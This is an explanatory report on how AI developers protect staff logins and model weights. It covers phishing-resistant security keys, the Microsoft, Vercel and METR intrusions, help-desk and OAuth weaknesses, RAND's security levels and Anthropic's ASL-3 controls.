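Suppose the attackers had tried this exchange with one of the three Cloudflare employees. They enter the stolen password on the real login page, which returns a challenge and a label, and they pass both to the employee through the fake page. The employee still suspects nothing and is ready to touch the device. At step 2, however, the browser supplies the fake page's address. At step 3 the device finds that the label belongs to the real address and does not sign. It returns the same error as for an unknown label, so the error doesn't reveal to the attackers that the label is genuine.

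The attackers could try to get around this by asking the device to register with the fake site. The device would create a new pair of keys, but the real site has no record of the new public key, so it would reject the signature at step 5. Replaying a recording of an earlier genuine login would also fail at that step, because the recorded signature is for an old challenge.

This protection works even if the employee doesn't notice that the page is fake. Lang and colleagues assumed from the start that most users would fall for a well-made fake page, and designed the security key so that those who did would reveal only their password.

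An attacker could still pass the address check if they can intercept network traffic and have fraudulently obtained a certificate for the real site's name. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* therefore distinguishes WebAuthn, which binds a login to the site's name, from channel binding, which ties the signature to one encrypted connection so that an attacker sitting between two connections can't pass it along. The smart cards of US government staff use channel binding. NIST considers it more secure but accepts both methods.

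Malware on the employee's own computer is a more likely problem. A security key doesn't identify which program on an infected laptop is making requests after the login.

### Why codes and prompts fail

The employee's phone and the company's server share a secret, and each combines it with the current time to compute the same six-digit code. The code is hard to guess, because NIST caps consecutive failed attempts at 100, which gives an attacker about one chance in 10,000 with a million possible codes. But a fake page can still relay the code. The server also has to store the secret, and a thief who copies it can generate codes. A site that uses FIDO2 stores only public keys, which can't produce a login.

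Phone prompts also fail against this attack. When the attackers enter the stolen password, the real site sends a prompt to the employee's phone. The employee approves it because it looks like part of a normal login, and the site opens a session for the attackers.

| Login method | What the employee does | What the attackers gain |
|---|---|---|
| Six-digit code | Types it into the fake page | A code they can use on the real page before it expires |
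| Approve-or-deny prompt | Approves it on the phone | A session on the real site |
| Prompt with a number to copy | Copies the number that the fake page passes on | A session on the real site |
| Security key | Touches the device, which refuses to sign | Only the password |

Codes and prompts don't meet NIST's 2025 definition of phishing resistance (SP 800-63-4), which applies however the victim reached the fake page, whether by text message, email or search result. NIST no longer accepts prompts that a user merely compares and approves, even for logins that don't have to be phishing-resistant, because people approve them without comparing.

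### Hardware-bound and synchronised passkeys

A passkey is a FIDO2 login credential that can replace a password. The private key of a hardware-bound passkey stays inside one security key or one protected chip, and software on the computer can't extract it. A cloud service copies the private key of a synchronised passkey to all of the owner's devices, so someone who buys a new phone doesn't have to register again with every site.

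Both kinds defeat the fake page because they work only with the site they were created for. To use a hardware-bound passkey, an attacker generally needs the physical device or control of a computer connected to it. An attacker may also be able to get a synchronised passkey through the cloud account that stores it. NIST's *Syncable Authenticators* lists risks including compromise of the cloud service, weak account recovery and passkey sharing. Some services let an owner send a passkey to another person's device.

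NIST sorts logins into three levels of assurance. Synchronised passkeys are allowed at the middle level, where NIST recommends phishing resistance and requires it for federal staff. They don't meet the highest level, which requires a private key that can't be exported. A site can tell synchronised passkeys from device-bound ones to some extent, because a WebAuthn response includes flags for whether a credential can be copied to other devices and whether it has been. Companies that manage their employees' devices can also restrict passkeys to approved ones.

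For an AI developer, hardware-bound passkeys make most sense for people who can reach model weights, change access rules or run the build system. If one of them uses a passkey synchronised through a personal account, the security of the weights depends partly on how that account is protected, which the company may not know. For other staff, a synchronised passkey is still far better than a one-time code. NIST similarly warns that public websites requiring proof of a device's make may push people back to login methods that are vulnerable to phishing.

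Security keys use a separate key pair for every site, so a company cannot cancel them all from one central list when an employee leaves or loses a device. NIST suggests a single company login for all the other applications, which leaves fewer registrations to remove. However, this login becomes more valuable to an attacker, as with Google's identity provider.

### What the effectiveness studies measured

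Three studies often cited in arguments for MFA don't all measure the same thing. Lang and colleagues analysed a two-year deployment of security keys in the mid-2010s, which began inside Google and spread to its public services. CyberScoop put Google's workforce at more than 50,000. Lang and colleagues concluded that the keys improved security and user satisfaction and reduced support costs.

A deployment like this is good evidence about support costs and whether people will put up with the devices, but weaker evidence about attacks, because it isn't a controlled trial. Google's staff also used codes from an app before 2017, according to Krebs on Security (2018), so the study doesn't describe a workplace where a key was the only way to log in. The later record is more relevant. Cloudflare wrote in 2022 that, like Google, it had seen no successful phishing since it introduced the keys. That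 covers only the attacks they detected, and both companies strengthened other defences over the same period.

The second study concerned ordinary Google accounts. *New research* (Thomas and Moscicki, 2019) reported on a year of work with New York University and the University of California, San Diego. The work covered 350,000 hijacking attempts, 1.2 million users and 14 kinds of login challenge, according to TechSpot's *Google study shows the importance of recovery phone numbers*. The figures below, from HotHardware's *Google Preaches Importance Of Basic Account Hygiene To Combat Hackers*, are the shares of attacks that three of the challenges blocked.

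| Challenge | Automated bots | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on a device | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Security key | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Only the last row measures phishing-resistant login. The others show how well ordinary MFA worked against attackers in 2019, and probably overstate how well it works now. The relay that Cloudflare saw in 2022 could defeat most kinds of code, and using one doesn't take special skill. Google also used these challenges when a sign-in looked suspicious, as Help Net Security's *How effective are login challenges at preventing Google account takeovers?* explains, so the results may not carry over directly to an employer that requires a key at every login.

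The column on targeted attacks matters most to an AI developer, because an intruder needs only one employee. A block rate that sounds reassuring for one person can therefore be poor for a company. If attackers target ten people, and each attempt is independent and fails as often as in the study, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, with prompts and 1 − 0.76¹⁰, or about 94%, with text-message codes. These figures are rough, because the study covered consumer accounts rather than staff accounts, and real attempts aren't independent, since the first person to report a message can protect the rest.

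In the third study, *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023), Meyer, Romero and colleagues at Microsoft examined business accounts that had shown suspicious activity. They estimated that ordinary MFA reduced the risk of compromise by 99.22% overall and by 98.56% for accounts with leaked passwords. Authenticator apps were more effective than text messages.

That 99% is an average and doesn't measure protection against a determined attacker, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. Thomas and Moscicki noted that most attempts on Google's accounts came from automated programs trying passwords leaked from other sites, and almost any second proof of identity stops those. If business accounts faced a similar mix of attacks, the average would be very high even if MFA failed for the few people whom a skilled attacker singled out. The accounts with MFA may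 also have belonged to more careful organisations. The study is a strong argument for turning on MFA wherever it is missing, but it doesn't show that codes are enough to protect someone with access to model weights.

### OpenAI's rules for staff and for customers

OpenAI uses YubiKeys, a common brand of security key, to protect its employees and infrastructure, according to *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access* (Mitchell, 2026). *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* makes the same claim, but it comes from Yubico, which sells the keys. Neither account specifies which internal systems require a key or whether staff can still log in another way. Cloudflare's experience suggests that these details matter a great deal.

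The rules for customers are much clearer. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) announced an optional setting for ChatGPT accounts that also covers Codex, the company's coding agent. The setting replaces passwords with passkeys or security keys, shortens sessions and turns off account recovery by email and text message. Users who turn it on have to set up two login methods. Axios' *OpenAI gives users option to ditch passwords* reported a discounted price of $68 for a pair of YubiKeys.

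OpenAI then made the setting compulsory for some members of Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives vetted security professionals models with fewer restrictions on defensive work. It introduced the requirement in two steps, which news coverage has often described as one.

| Date in 2026 | What began | Who it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 30 April | Advanced Account Security became available | Holders of personal ChatGPT accounts who chose it |
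| 1 June | The setting became compulsory, with software passkeys still allowed | Individual members using the models most capable in cybersecurity |
| 1 September | A physical security key became compulsory | Individual members of the programme |

Some of the confusion comes from Yubico's announcements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI requires stronger authentication for users of its most powerful AI models* carried one in which the company described the June requirement and said protections such as hardware-backed passkeys were no longer optional. On 1 September, Yubico (2026) wrote that Advanced Account Security "goes live today", although the setting had been available for four months. OpenAI told individual users to enrol in the setting and configure a physical key by 1 September. Mitchell reported in July that members who missed the deadline would go back to the default models.

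Under the April announcement, organisations could instead attest that their company login was phishing-resistant. The programme has since become Daybreak Trusted Access, and OpenAI now accepts individual applications only for the lower of its two tiers, Daybreak Blue. The more permissive tier, Daybreak Red, is for approved organisations. A rule about individuals' keys therefore does not cover most of the people with the widest access, whose protection depends on what their employers have set up.

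The requirement may also be weaker than it sounds. OpenAI's help page *Advanced Account Security* lists a passkey plus a hardware key as a valid combination for the setting in general. If a member of the programme registers a physical key but also keeps a synchronised passkey, an attacker who takes over the cloud account that syncs the passkey could log in without the physical key. OpenAI would have to refuse the synchronised passkey at login to prevent this.

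These rules protect access to a finished model. In the small access graph, a customer is outside all eight parts of the environment and sends requests to the model servers. An intruder with a stolen customer account can send the same requests, which is serious if the model is good at finding software flaws, but has no path to the weights. An intruder with a stolen staff login takes the place of the researcher's laptop in the graph and can follow every arrow that leads from it. Requiring security keys for one group does not protect the other group's accounts.

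The two can overlap when one AI developer is another's customer. A small company might let Codex work on its training code, so someone who stole an account could reach its repository. Advanced Account Security isn't available for enterprise-managed accounts, so such a company would have to enforce security keys through its own login system.

Programs such as training jobs also can't use security keys directly, because they can't touch a device. Programs that call OpenAI's models present an API key, a bearer credential that a person can copy however securely they logged in. For GPT-6 Cyber, one of its specialised models, OpenAI also checks whether API requests come from an approved network address. This check blocks a thief who uses a copied API key on a machine outside the approved network, but not an intruder on a server inside it.

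## Microsoft in 2023–2024 and Vercel in 2026: entry through neglected accounts and connected applications

Cloudflare's security keys kept intruders out because every staff login required one. Intruders got into Microsoft in 2023 and Vercel in 2026 without facing such a login. The Microsoft intruders found an old test account with only a password, and the Vercel intruders used permissions that an employee had given to another company's AI tool.

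### From a test account to Microsoft's email

Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for a group that the US and UK governments identify as Russia's foreign intelligence service. According to Microsoft (2024), the intrusion began in late November 2023 and the company detected it on 12 January. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation-state attack* (2024) gives the route in more detail. A familiar control could have blocked each step:

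1. The group guessed the password of an account in an old test tenant. A tenant is an organisation's separate area in Microsoft's cloud, with its own accounts and rules. The account had no MFA. Even a code sent by text message, the weakest kind, would probably have stopped someone who had only guessed a password. Deleting the account would have worked too.
2. From there, the group took over an old test application that had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate systems. Under least privilege, a test application would have had no such access.
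3. The group created new applications and used the old one to give them access to mailboxes. Multi-party approval, a rule that two authorised people must consent to a sensitive action, could have blocked this. Microsoft also recommends an alert whenever an application receives this permission.
4. The new applications copied emails and attachments. Microsoft's email service can restrict an application to the mailboxes it needs, but that only helps if an intruder can't grant a broader permission, as this group did.

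The third step is the problem Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated with a user named O'Hara, whose access depended on who could change the list of permitted readers. An administrator checking which applications could read email might have passed over the old test application, because the danger was that it could let other applications read email. By the fourth step, checking every request wouldn't have helped much, because the new applications had valid credentials and permission.

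The group read a very small percentage of Microsoft's corporate mailboxes, but these included those of senior leaders and of cybersecurity and legal staff. It seems to have started by looking for what Microsoft knew about the group itself. In January, Microsoft had no evidence that the intruders had reached customers' systems, production systems, source code or AI systems.

Less than two months later, in March, Microsoft (2024) reported that the group was using secrets from the stolen emails to gain further access and had reached some source code repositories and internal systems. Microsoft and its customers had emailed each other some of those secrets. The company still had no evidence that the group had compromised the systems Microsoft hosts for customers.

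A key pasted into an email gives anyone who can read the mailbox a way into whatever the key opens, even though nobody approved that access. The small access graph misses this path because it has no point for email, and few security teams would think of a mailbox as a way into a repository. Keeping secrets out of email removes the path. Since people will sometimes paste them anyway, it also helps to use keys that expire quickly or work only from one device.

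### One employee's "Allow All" at Vercel

Companies use Vercel's cloud platform to build and host websites. In June 2025 a small company, Context.ai, released AI agents that could write documents and act in a user's other applications. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) states that at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel (2026) describes what followed. The table pairs each step with a control that could have stopped it.

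| What the intruder did | Control |
|---|---|
| Stole access tokens from Context.ai's cloud systems | Tokens that work only from Context.ai's own servers |
| Used one to take over the employee's Google Workspace account | A rule that staff may connect only approved applications |
| Got from there into the employee's Vercel account | A separate login with a security key |
| Moved into a Vercel environment and read customers' settings | Narrower access for the employee, and storage that never shows a secret again |

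Of these controls, the rule about approved applications looks strongest, because it would have kept Context.ai from receiving a token for the employee's work account. Context.ai believes that Vercel's settings allowed the grant, though it has an interest in sharing the blame. Bound tokens would have stopped the intruder only if they were used outside Context.ai's servers. Vercel doesn't explain how the intruder got from the Google account to the Vercel account, so it is unclear whether a separate login would have been enough.

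The settings that the intruder read are called environment variables, which a program loads when it starts and which often include passwords and keys. Vercel lets customers mark a variable as sensitive, which prevents anyone from reading its value later. The intruder read variables without that mark, belonging to what Vercel calls a limited subset of customers. The investigation later found a small number of additional compromised accounts, but Vercel doesn't give totals.

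The intruder took variables that were misleadingly called "non-sensitive". Vercel told customers that these variables could contain database passwords and signing keys, and advised replacing them as a priority. Its chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said that Vercel encrypts all stored customer data and that the attackers used the non-sensitive variables to gain further access, according to The Stack. Encryption didn't protect these variables from an account with permission to read them.

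Vercel doesn't report that the intruder read any variable marked sensitive. It also publishes software packages that other developers install, and an intruder could have used these to spread further. Vercel confirmed with GitHub, Microsoft and two other organisations that none of its packages on npm, a public software library, had been compromised. It closed the incident on 16 October, six months after it first published details.

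Context.ai had discovered the intrusion into its systems in March. It hired investigators, informed one affected customer and shut the systems down. It learned about the stolen tokens only in April, partly from information Vercel supplied. Shutting down a server doesn't cancel tokens already copied from it. Context.ai also had no business contact at Vercel to warn, because Vercel wasn't a customer.

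### Accounts outside the policy

A security key can't protect an account that doesn't require it, a session that is already open, or the procedure for replacing a lost key. It also doesn't control what an application does with the permissions a user has granted it.

The old test account at Microsoft is an example of the first problem, and Microsoft has since found many more. By September 2024 it had removed 730,000 unused applications and 5.75 million inactive tenants, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2024). It also began giving new test tenants secure settings by default and a limited lifetime. By April 2025 it had removed 6.3 million tenants in total. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that the number of applications removed had reached 1.4 million by July 2026.

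Microsoft's progress on phishing-resistant MFA looks even better, but the figures don't all measure the same thing. The first row below comes from an April 2025 Microsoft update, and the second from the company's *Securing our future* (2025).

| Date | Share with phishing-resistant MFA | What Microsoft counted |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 92% | Employees' everyday work accounts |
| November 2025 | 99.6% | Employees and devices |
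| July 2026 | 99.97% | Pairs of a user and a device |

Practical 365's *Practical protection learning from Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative* points out that the first figure excludes service accounts. An account in a forgotten test tenant might not be counted in any of the three figures. Even the last figure leaves 300 pairs per million unprotected, and an intruder needs only one that gives useful access.

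The remedy is to cover every tenant and account, which has to start with a list of them. The company can then delete those nobody uses and require MFA that account owners can't switch off. Deletion is probably more valuable, because a deleted account needs no further attention.

### Sessions stolen after login

A session cookie is the token that keeps a browser logged in to a website. It is normally a bearer credential, so if malware on a laptop copies it, the thief can use the account from elsewhere, however strong the original login was. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026), in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, argue that software alone can't reliably prevent this copying on any operating system, because advanced malware can read the files and memory where the browser keeps its cookies.

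Their team at Google therefore makes the copy less useful. Device Bound Session Credentials, or DBSC, work as follows:

1. At login, the laptop's security chip creates a pair of matching keys. The private key never leaves the chip.
2. The website stores the public key and gives the browser a cookie that expires soon.
3. To get the next cookie, the browser proves that it can still use the private key.
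4. A thief on another machine can use a copied cookie until it expires, but can't renew it.

DPoP, the binding method described earlier, requires a signature with every request. DBSC requires one only at each renewal, so a stolen cookie still works for a short time. In return, a website only has to add pages for registration and renewal, and the rest of the site can keep using cookies.

Google has seen a "significant reduction" in session theft where DBSC is in use, but Ackerman and colleagues give no figure. As with DPoP, malware that stays on the laptop can still use the session from there. If a device lacks a suitable chip, the browser falls back to ordinary cookies. Single sign-on is a bigger concern for companies, because the binding at the identity provider doesn't yet extend to the applications users open through it. A developer's session with the identity provider could be protected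 while the cookie for their code repository is not.

Zorz (2026) reports in *Vercel ties login sessions to devices, rolls out AI security reviews* that Vercel began introducing DBSC in November 2026, when only Chrome on Mac and Windows supported it. Vercel moved slowly, partly because connected applications produced many special cases. It was also working on DPoP for its command-line tool. DBSC wouldn't have prevented the theft that started the April incident, because the stolen token was on Context.ai's servers, not in the employee's browser.

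### Account recovery and help desks

Companies need a way to let employees back in when they lose their phones or security keys. A caller posing as a locked-out employee may persuade the help desk to issue a new password or register the caller's device in place of the employee's. The caller can then get through the strong login, and the employee no longer can.

Voice phishing, in which the attacker phones the victim, has become a common way to break in. It started 11% of the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025, against 6% for email phishing (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). For cloud systems alone, the share was 23%, the largest of any method (SecurityWeek, 2026). These figures include calls to ordinary employees, so they don't show how often account recovery was the weak point. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds,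 Mandiant finds* describes one group tracked by Mandiant that did target account recovery, by impersonating employees who wanted their passwords reset or their MFA changed.

A caller may need very little to get login details from a help desk. In a lawsuit reported by The Record, Clorox, which makes cleaning products, alleges that Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk, gave login details to a caller in August 2023 without verifying who it was. Clorox says it had told Cognizant never to do this, and that recordings of the calls exist. These are one side's claims in a legal dispute, but if they're right, Clorox had a sensible rule and no mechanism that forced staff to follow it.

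Verified recovery means that replacing a login method requires proof about as strong as the method itself. By September 2024, Microsoft had introduced video checks for setup and recovery for 95% of its internal users. OpenAI's customer setting, described in the previous section, is stricter. According to Axios, support staff can't restore access to an account that uses it, so an attacker can't get in by persuading them. This works for a ChatGPT account because the user registers two login methods and accepts the risk of losing both.

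An AI developer needs a way to restore access for a researcher who has lost both keys. It could issue a spare key in advance and require people to collect any further replacement in person. For those who can access model weights, it could also require a second employee to approve the replacement. A remote researcher would sometimes lose a day or two of work, which seems acceptable for a small group.

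### Permissions delegated to applications

OAuth is a standard that lets an application use someone's account without knowing the password. An employee might log in with a security key and see a screen that lists the permissions the application requests. Once the employee approves, the application receives its own tokens. Some permissions let it keep working when the employee is away, and Microsoft warns that such access doesn't require a second factor. An intruder who controls the application can also keep access after losing the account that approved it.

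Some permissions let an application act for one user and reach at most what that user can reach. The Vercel employee granted this kind of access. Other permissions let an application act in its own name and read everybody's data, as the new applications at Microsoft did with email. A single mistake is worse with these broader permissions, but access on behalf of one user is harder to track because every employee can usually grant it.

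Attackers can sometimes get in without breaking into the application's maker. Help Net Security reports that in one 2025 campaign, callers persuaded employees to authorise the attackers' own versions of well-known business applications. A security key doesn't prevent this, because the employee logs in to the genuine site and then approves the attackers' application there.

The remedy is to review what applications may do before anyone connects them and regularly afterwards. A company can block new connections by default and keep a list of approved applications, each with only the permissions it needs. Google requires every exception to BeyondCorp to have an owner and an expiry date, and the same rule would suit these permissions well. Existing applications take longer to fix. Microsoft's *Secure Future Initiative what's new* reports that a programme to reduce highly privileged applications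 was 78% complete in late 2025, after the company had moved thousands of them to narrower permissions.

### Why AI developers are exposed

Researchers at AI companies constantly try new tools, many of which are useful only with broad access. A coding assistant has to read the repository and often change it. A data tool needs access to the storage that holds the training data. Each connection means trusting another company's servers, and some of those companies are as small and new as Context.ai.

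Suppose an intruder uses one such connection in the small access graph by breaking into the maker of a coding assistant that can submit changes to the repository. In the original graph, the intruder can get from the repository to the build system and then to every other part, including the weights, except the laptop. If a second person has to approve each change, and the assistant can't give that approval, the intruder is confined to the repository, though the training methods stored there are still exposed.

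Even a tool that gives no access to model weights can leak data. Axios reported that a 2025 breach tied to Mixpanel, an analytics company, exposed names, email addresses and device details of OpenAI customers.

AI developers also run many programs that need credentials but can't use a security key, which a person has to touch. These credentials are easy to mismanage. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin* (2026) covered a scan of 3,074 gateways, programs that pass requests on to AI models. The security company Wiz found that 294 accepted a well-known example key as the administrator's. This exposed the gateways' keys for model providers and, in tests, gave access to cloud accounts. Requiring every employee to use a security key would not have prevented this.

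METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had a similar problem in March 2026. A researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server behind a Google login, but a flaw in the AI-written program silently turned the login off (METR, 2026). An attacker found the server, stole its key for calling AI models, and spent about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR didn't notice sooner because its experiments normally use models heavily and the key had no spending limit.

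Least privilege limited the damage. The researcher had no sensitive access, and the key worked only for publicly available models. METR stores credentials for unreleased models separately, behind information barriers. It found no sign that the attacker had gained access to anything beyond the one key.

A second incident showed how such a barrier can fail. In May a group repeatedly probed METR's public systems, sent phishing messages to staff and tried to obtain application permissions. At the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a tool for querying one of its databases. The database was supposed to hold only results from non-sensitive models, but some sensitive data had ended up in it. Even when a database's permissions are as narrow as intended, they can expose secrets if somebody stores the wrong data there. METR found no evidence that the attackers reached any of the sensitive data.

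### Failures of coverage or of the method

Defenders of strong login can argue that the Microsoft and Vercel intrusions don't disprove the method, because neither company had applied it everywhere. Microsoft says that if the same team set up the test tenant today, company policy would enforce MFA. Forrester's *Not A Vendor, Still A Breach* makes a related argument about Vercel, that the attackers exploited a "definition gap". A tool that one employee had signed up for apparently didn't count as a vendor, although it had a vendor's access.

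Any MFA would probably have been enough to protect Microsoft's test account. But the token stolen from Context.ai would have opened the account at Vercel even if every employee had been given a security key, because an application with a token doesn't log in.

The reply is more convincing as a defence of strong login, least privilege and zero trust together, since a rule about approved applications is part of least privilege. But then "coverage" has to include every application permission, recovery procedure and key in an old email. Microsoft has far more security staff than most AI developers and was still closing gaps in July 2026, two and a half years after it detected the intrusion. If hardly anyone can reach full coverage, the method has a practical weakness. If its defenders blame every failure on incomplete coverage, no intrusion could count as evidence against it.

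It would help to settle this if victims reported which controls were in force on each account, session and application an intruder used. Vercel, for example, doesn't say what kind of login the employee's accounts required. The coverage explanation is right if intruders nearly always pass through something the controls didn't cover, but the method is at fault if they often get through with every control working.

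Companies could also publish the number of account takeovers next to their coverage figures. If incomplete coverage is the main problem, takeovers should fall steeply as coverage approaches 100%, and most of the remaining ones should involve the accounts left out. If attackers mostly switch to using stolen tokens and deceiving help desks, the total will fall much less. Mandiant's figures for voice and email phishing may reflect such a switch, but they are shares of the intrusions it investigated, not rates of attack, and Kutscher doesn't separate victims with phishing-resistant login from the rest.

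Both tests depend on knowing what the controls covered. A company can't learn that from its own inventory, but it can check the inventory against an independent source such as network logs. If the logs show 200 applications in use during a month and the inventory lists 180 of them, the inventory covers about 90% of active applications, even if a dashboard based on it reports that 100% comply. The share for all applications is probably lower, because a forgotten one, like Microsoft's old test application, may not appear in the logs until an intruder uses it.

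## RAND's security levels and Anthropic's ASL-3 standard: what is demanded for model weights

How strong a company's access controls should be depends on who might try to steal its model weights. A criminal may look for one reused password, while an intelligence agency can recruit an employee who already has the right permissions. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research organisation RAND (2024) sorted attackers into five classes and described the security needed to stop each one. RAND's five security levels have become the usual scale for discussing how well AI developers protect their models.

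### Five classes of attacker

RAND based the operational capacity (OC) classes on the literature and on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It defines each class by the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Class | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
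| OC2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicate, or an insider | Ten experienced people, several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | State agency on a standard operation | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | Leading state on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

Insiders are in the same class as crime syndicates, despite having far less money, because they already have access. The most capable states can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, so a developer could face one without being a high priority for any state.

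RAND also catalogued 38 routes to the weights, in nine groups. They include unpatched software, stolen logins, compromised suppliers, wiretaps, bribery and a military takeover of the building. For each route and class of attacker, RAND estimated the chance that one operation would succeed against an ordinary technology company with only basic security. It counted any step that brought the attacker closer to the weights as a success.

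The estimated chance of successfully deceiving staff ranges from 40–60% for an amateur to over 80% for a crime syndicate. Bribing or persuading an employee has at most a 20% chance of success for the two weakest classes of attacker and 60–80% for the third. Getting an agent hired is unlikely to work for anyone below OC4, but a leading state would succeed more than 80% of the time. These figures are rounded expert judgements, and the experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers. RAND thinks the estimates may be too low, because states' most advanced attacks often stay secret for years.

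Phishing-resistant login blocks one common way of deceiving staff but doesn't help against a bribed employee or a hired agent. Least privilege helps against both if their jobs don't require access to the weights. RAND stresses that extra spending on one group of attack routes doesn't make up for a gap in another. For example, a company with excellent login security can still lose its weights through a forgotten copy on a poorly protected server.

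### What each level asks for

The security levels, SL1 to SL5, match the classes of attacker, so an SL3 system can probably stop an OC3 attacker. Each level includes the requirements of all the levels below it. RAND measures zero trust on a four-stage scale from the agency CISA, running from "Traditional", with mostly manual rules, to "Optimal", with largely automatic ones.

| Level | Zero trust | Least privilege | MFA | Who may reach the weights |
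|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Traditional | A few standard roles with the lowest privileges they need | Usually a password plus a text message or app | Relevant groups of employees |
| SL2 | Initial | Frequent removal of unneeded permissions | Security keys for sensitive actions, with a new check after about a minute | Relevant employees, including the whole development team |
| SL3 | Advanced | No persistent access; two people approve changes to sensitive code | As SL2 | At most 100, 50 or 20 people, depending on the kind of access |
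| SL4 | Optimal | At least a day's wait before changes to the code that handles weights | As SL2, with long random passwords | No new number; special hardware handles outside connections |
| SL5 | As SL4 | Nobody works on the system alone | As SL4, with no way to recover a lost key | No new number; an isolated network or sealed devices hold the weights |

"Traditional" is the stage before a company adopts zero trust, so SL1 requires very little in that column. RAND requires no stronger kind of login above SL2, which already requires security keys, and no later stage of zero trust above SL4. Most of the added protection against states comes from isolation, guards, special hardware and larger security teams. At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points.

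SL3 limits how many people may have each kind of access to the weights. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights in an environment that restricts how much data comes out. Up to 50 may work freely with them on an isolated network, in a room where nobody may carry storage devices in or out. Up to 20 may copy them, and each full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. Everyone else uses functions that the security team has reviewed, such as one that takes text and returns text.

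This would disrupt research. RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and studying how they work internally gives its users the full weights, which breaks the SL3 rules. Some of the experts said weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Better interfaces would ease the conflict, because a researcher who can run experiments without being able to copy the model poses much less risk.

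RAND's example shows how easily such an interface could allow too much output. RAND suggests giving each approved researcher 1 GB of output a month, with at most 50 accounts receiving this quota. One researcher would need more than 80 years to remove a terabyte, but 50 accounts together could do it in 20 months. RAND also advises developers to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the full file, since a thief could copy the weights at lower precision and might not need all of them. On that assumption, 50 accounts could remove the useful part of a one-terabyte model in only two months.

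For a one-terabyte model, those quotas add up to 60% of the weights a year, but RAND suggests a total of less than 1% for the same kind of interface. The total matters more than the individual quotas because an intruder who controls the quota system could use every account.

### Work on the highest level

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. That level would require a network with no outside connection, or sealed devices that can run a model but can't release its weights. RAND knew of no such device for AI models. Some other required changes, such as redesigning data centres, could take years.

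Later work has mostly been planning. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, which in May 2025 aimed to give US developers the option of SL5 within three years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, chip suppliers and data-centre operators. They are drawing up a technical roadmap and a standard. Thiergart was unsure whether a company could run models for customers under SL5. The industry also can't copy government practice directly, because it employs many foreign citizens and doesn't have time to move its whole supply chain to the US.

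In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, proposes a national effort to reach that level. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, want the US government to treat the security of these companies as its own responsibility. The case for this is that a stolen model could harm people who have no say in the developer's security budget. However, government involvement does not guarantee security. RAND's examples of well-defended organisations that suffered severe breaches include several US intelligence agencies.

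### Anthropic's ASL-3 measures

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the measures the company introduced with its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025. ASL-3 is Anthropic's own standard and doesn't correspond to RAND's SL3. It applies to models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or use weapons such as biological ones. Anthropic hadn't established that Claude Opus 4 was such a model, but couldn't rule it out.

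The company added more than 100 security controls. It gives particular attention to four of them:

- **Two-party authorisation.** An employee who needs the weights logs in with a security key, gives a reason and gets a second person's consent. The permission then expires.
- **Limits on outgoing bandwidth.** Anthropic restricts how fast data can leave the environments that hold the weights. It calls these controls preliminary.
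- **Control of software on staff machines.** Only approved programs may run, which blocks simpler kinds of malware.
- **Change management.** Some changes to important code need extra reviews. Each change carries a cryptographic signature, and named teams are responsible for critical parts.

In the small access graph, change management could remove the arrow from the repository to the build system. Software control would make it harder for malware to take over the laptop, but it wouldn't stop a thief who already has the open laptop. Bandwidth limits would only slow down a thief who had already reached the weights.

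Two-party authorisation applies to employees who ask for the weights, but the thief in the example could reach the weights through the cluster's shared service account without asking anyone. A developer therefore also has to restrict what the cluster's jobs can read. OpenAI, which has its own approval system, faces the same problem.

Anthropic also uses Claude to help review routine code changes, mainly in less sensitive files. This saves engineers' time, but if Claude misses a particular trick once, it will probably miss it again. For code that controls access to weights, an independent human review is worth the delay.

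At the time, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related roles, just over the 5% that RAND suggests for SL3 at a large company. Anthropic also said it was still reducing "exceptions and bypasses to our controls", but didn't say how many there were. The Microsoft intrusion showed that one exception can be enough to let an attacker in.

### The attackers outside ASL-3

Anthropic designed ASL-3 to stop criminals, terrorist groups, corporate spies, politically motivated hackers and employees who pose what it calls a basic insider risk. The standard also covers state programmes that attack many targets with widely known methods. It does not cover states that single out Anthropic, about ten other groups with comparable resources, sophisticated insiders or employees working for a state.

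Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes "sophisticated insiders", the employees who would need the fewest steps to steal a model. Anthropic defines them by access rather than skill, as people who have standing access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process the weights. The standard therefore covers an expert hacker in the sales department who lacks this access, but not an unskilled employee who has it.

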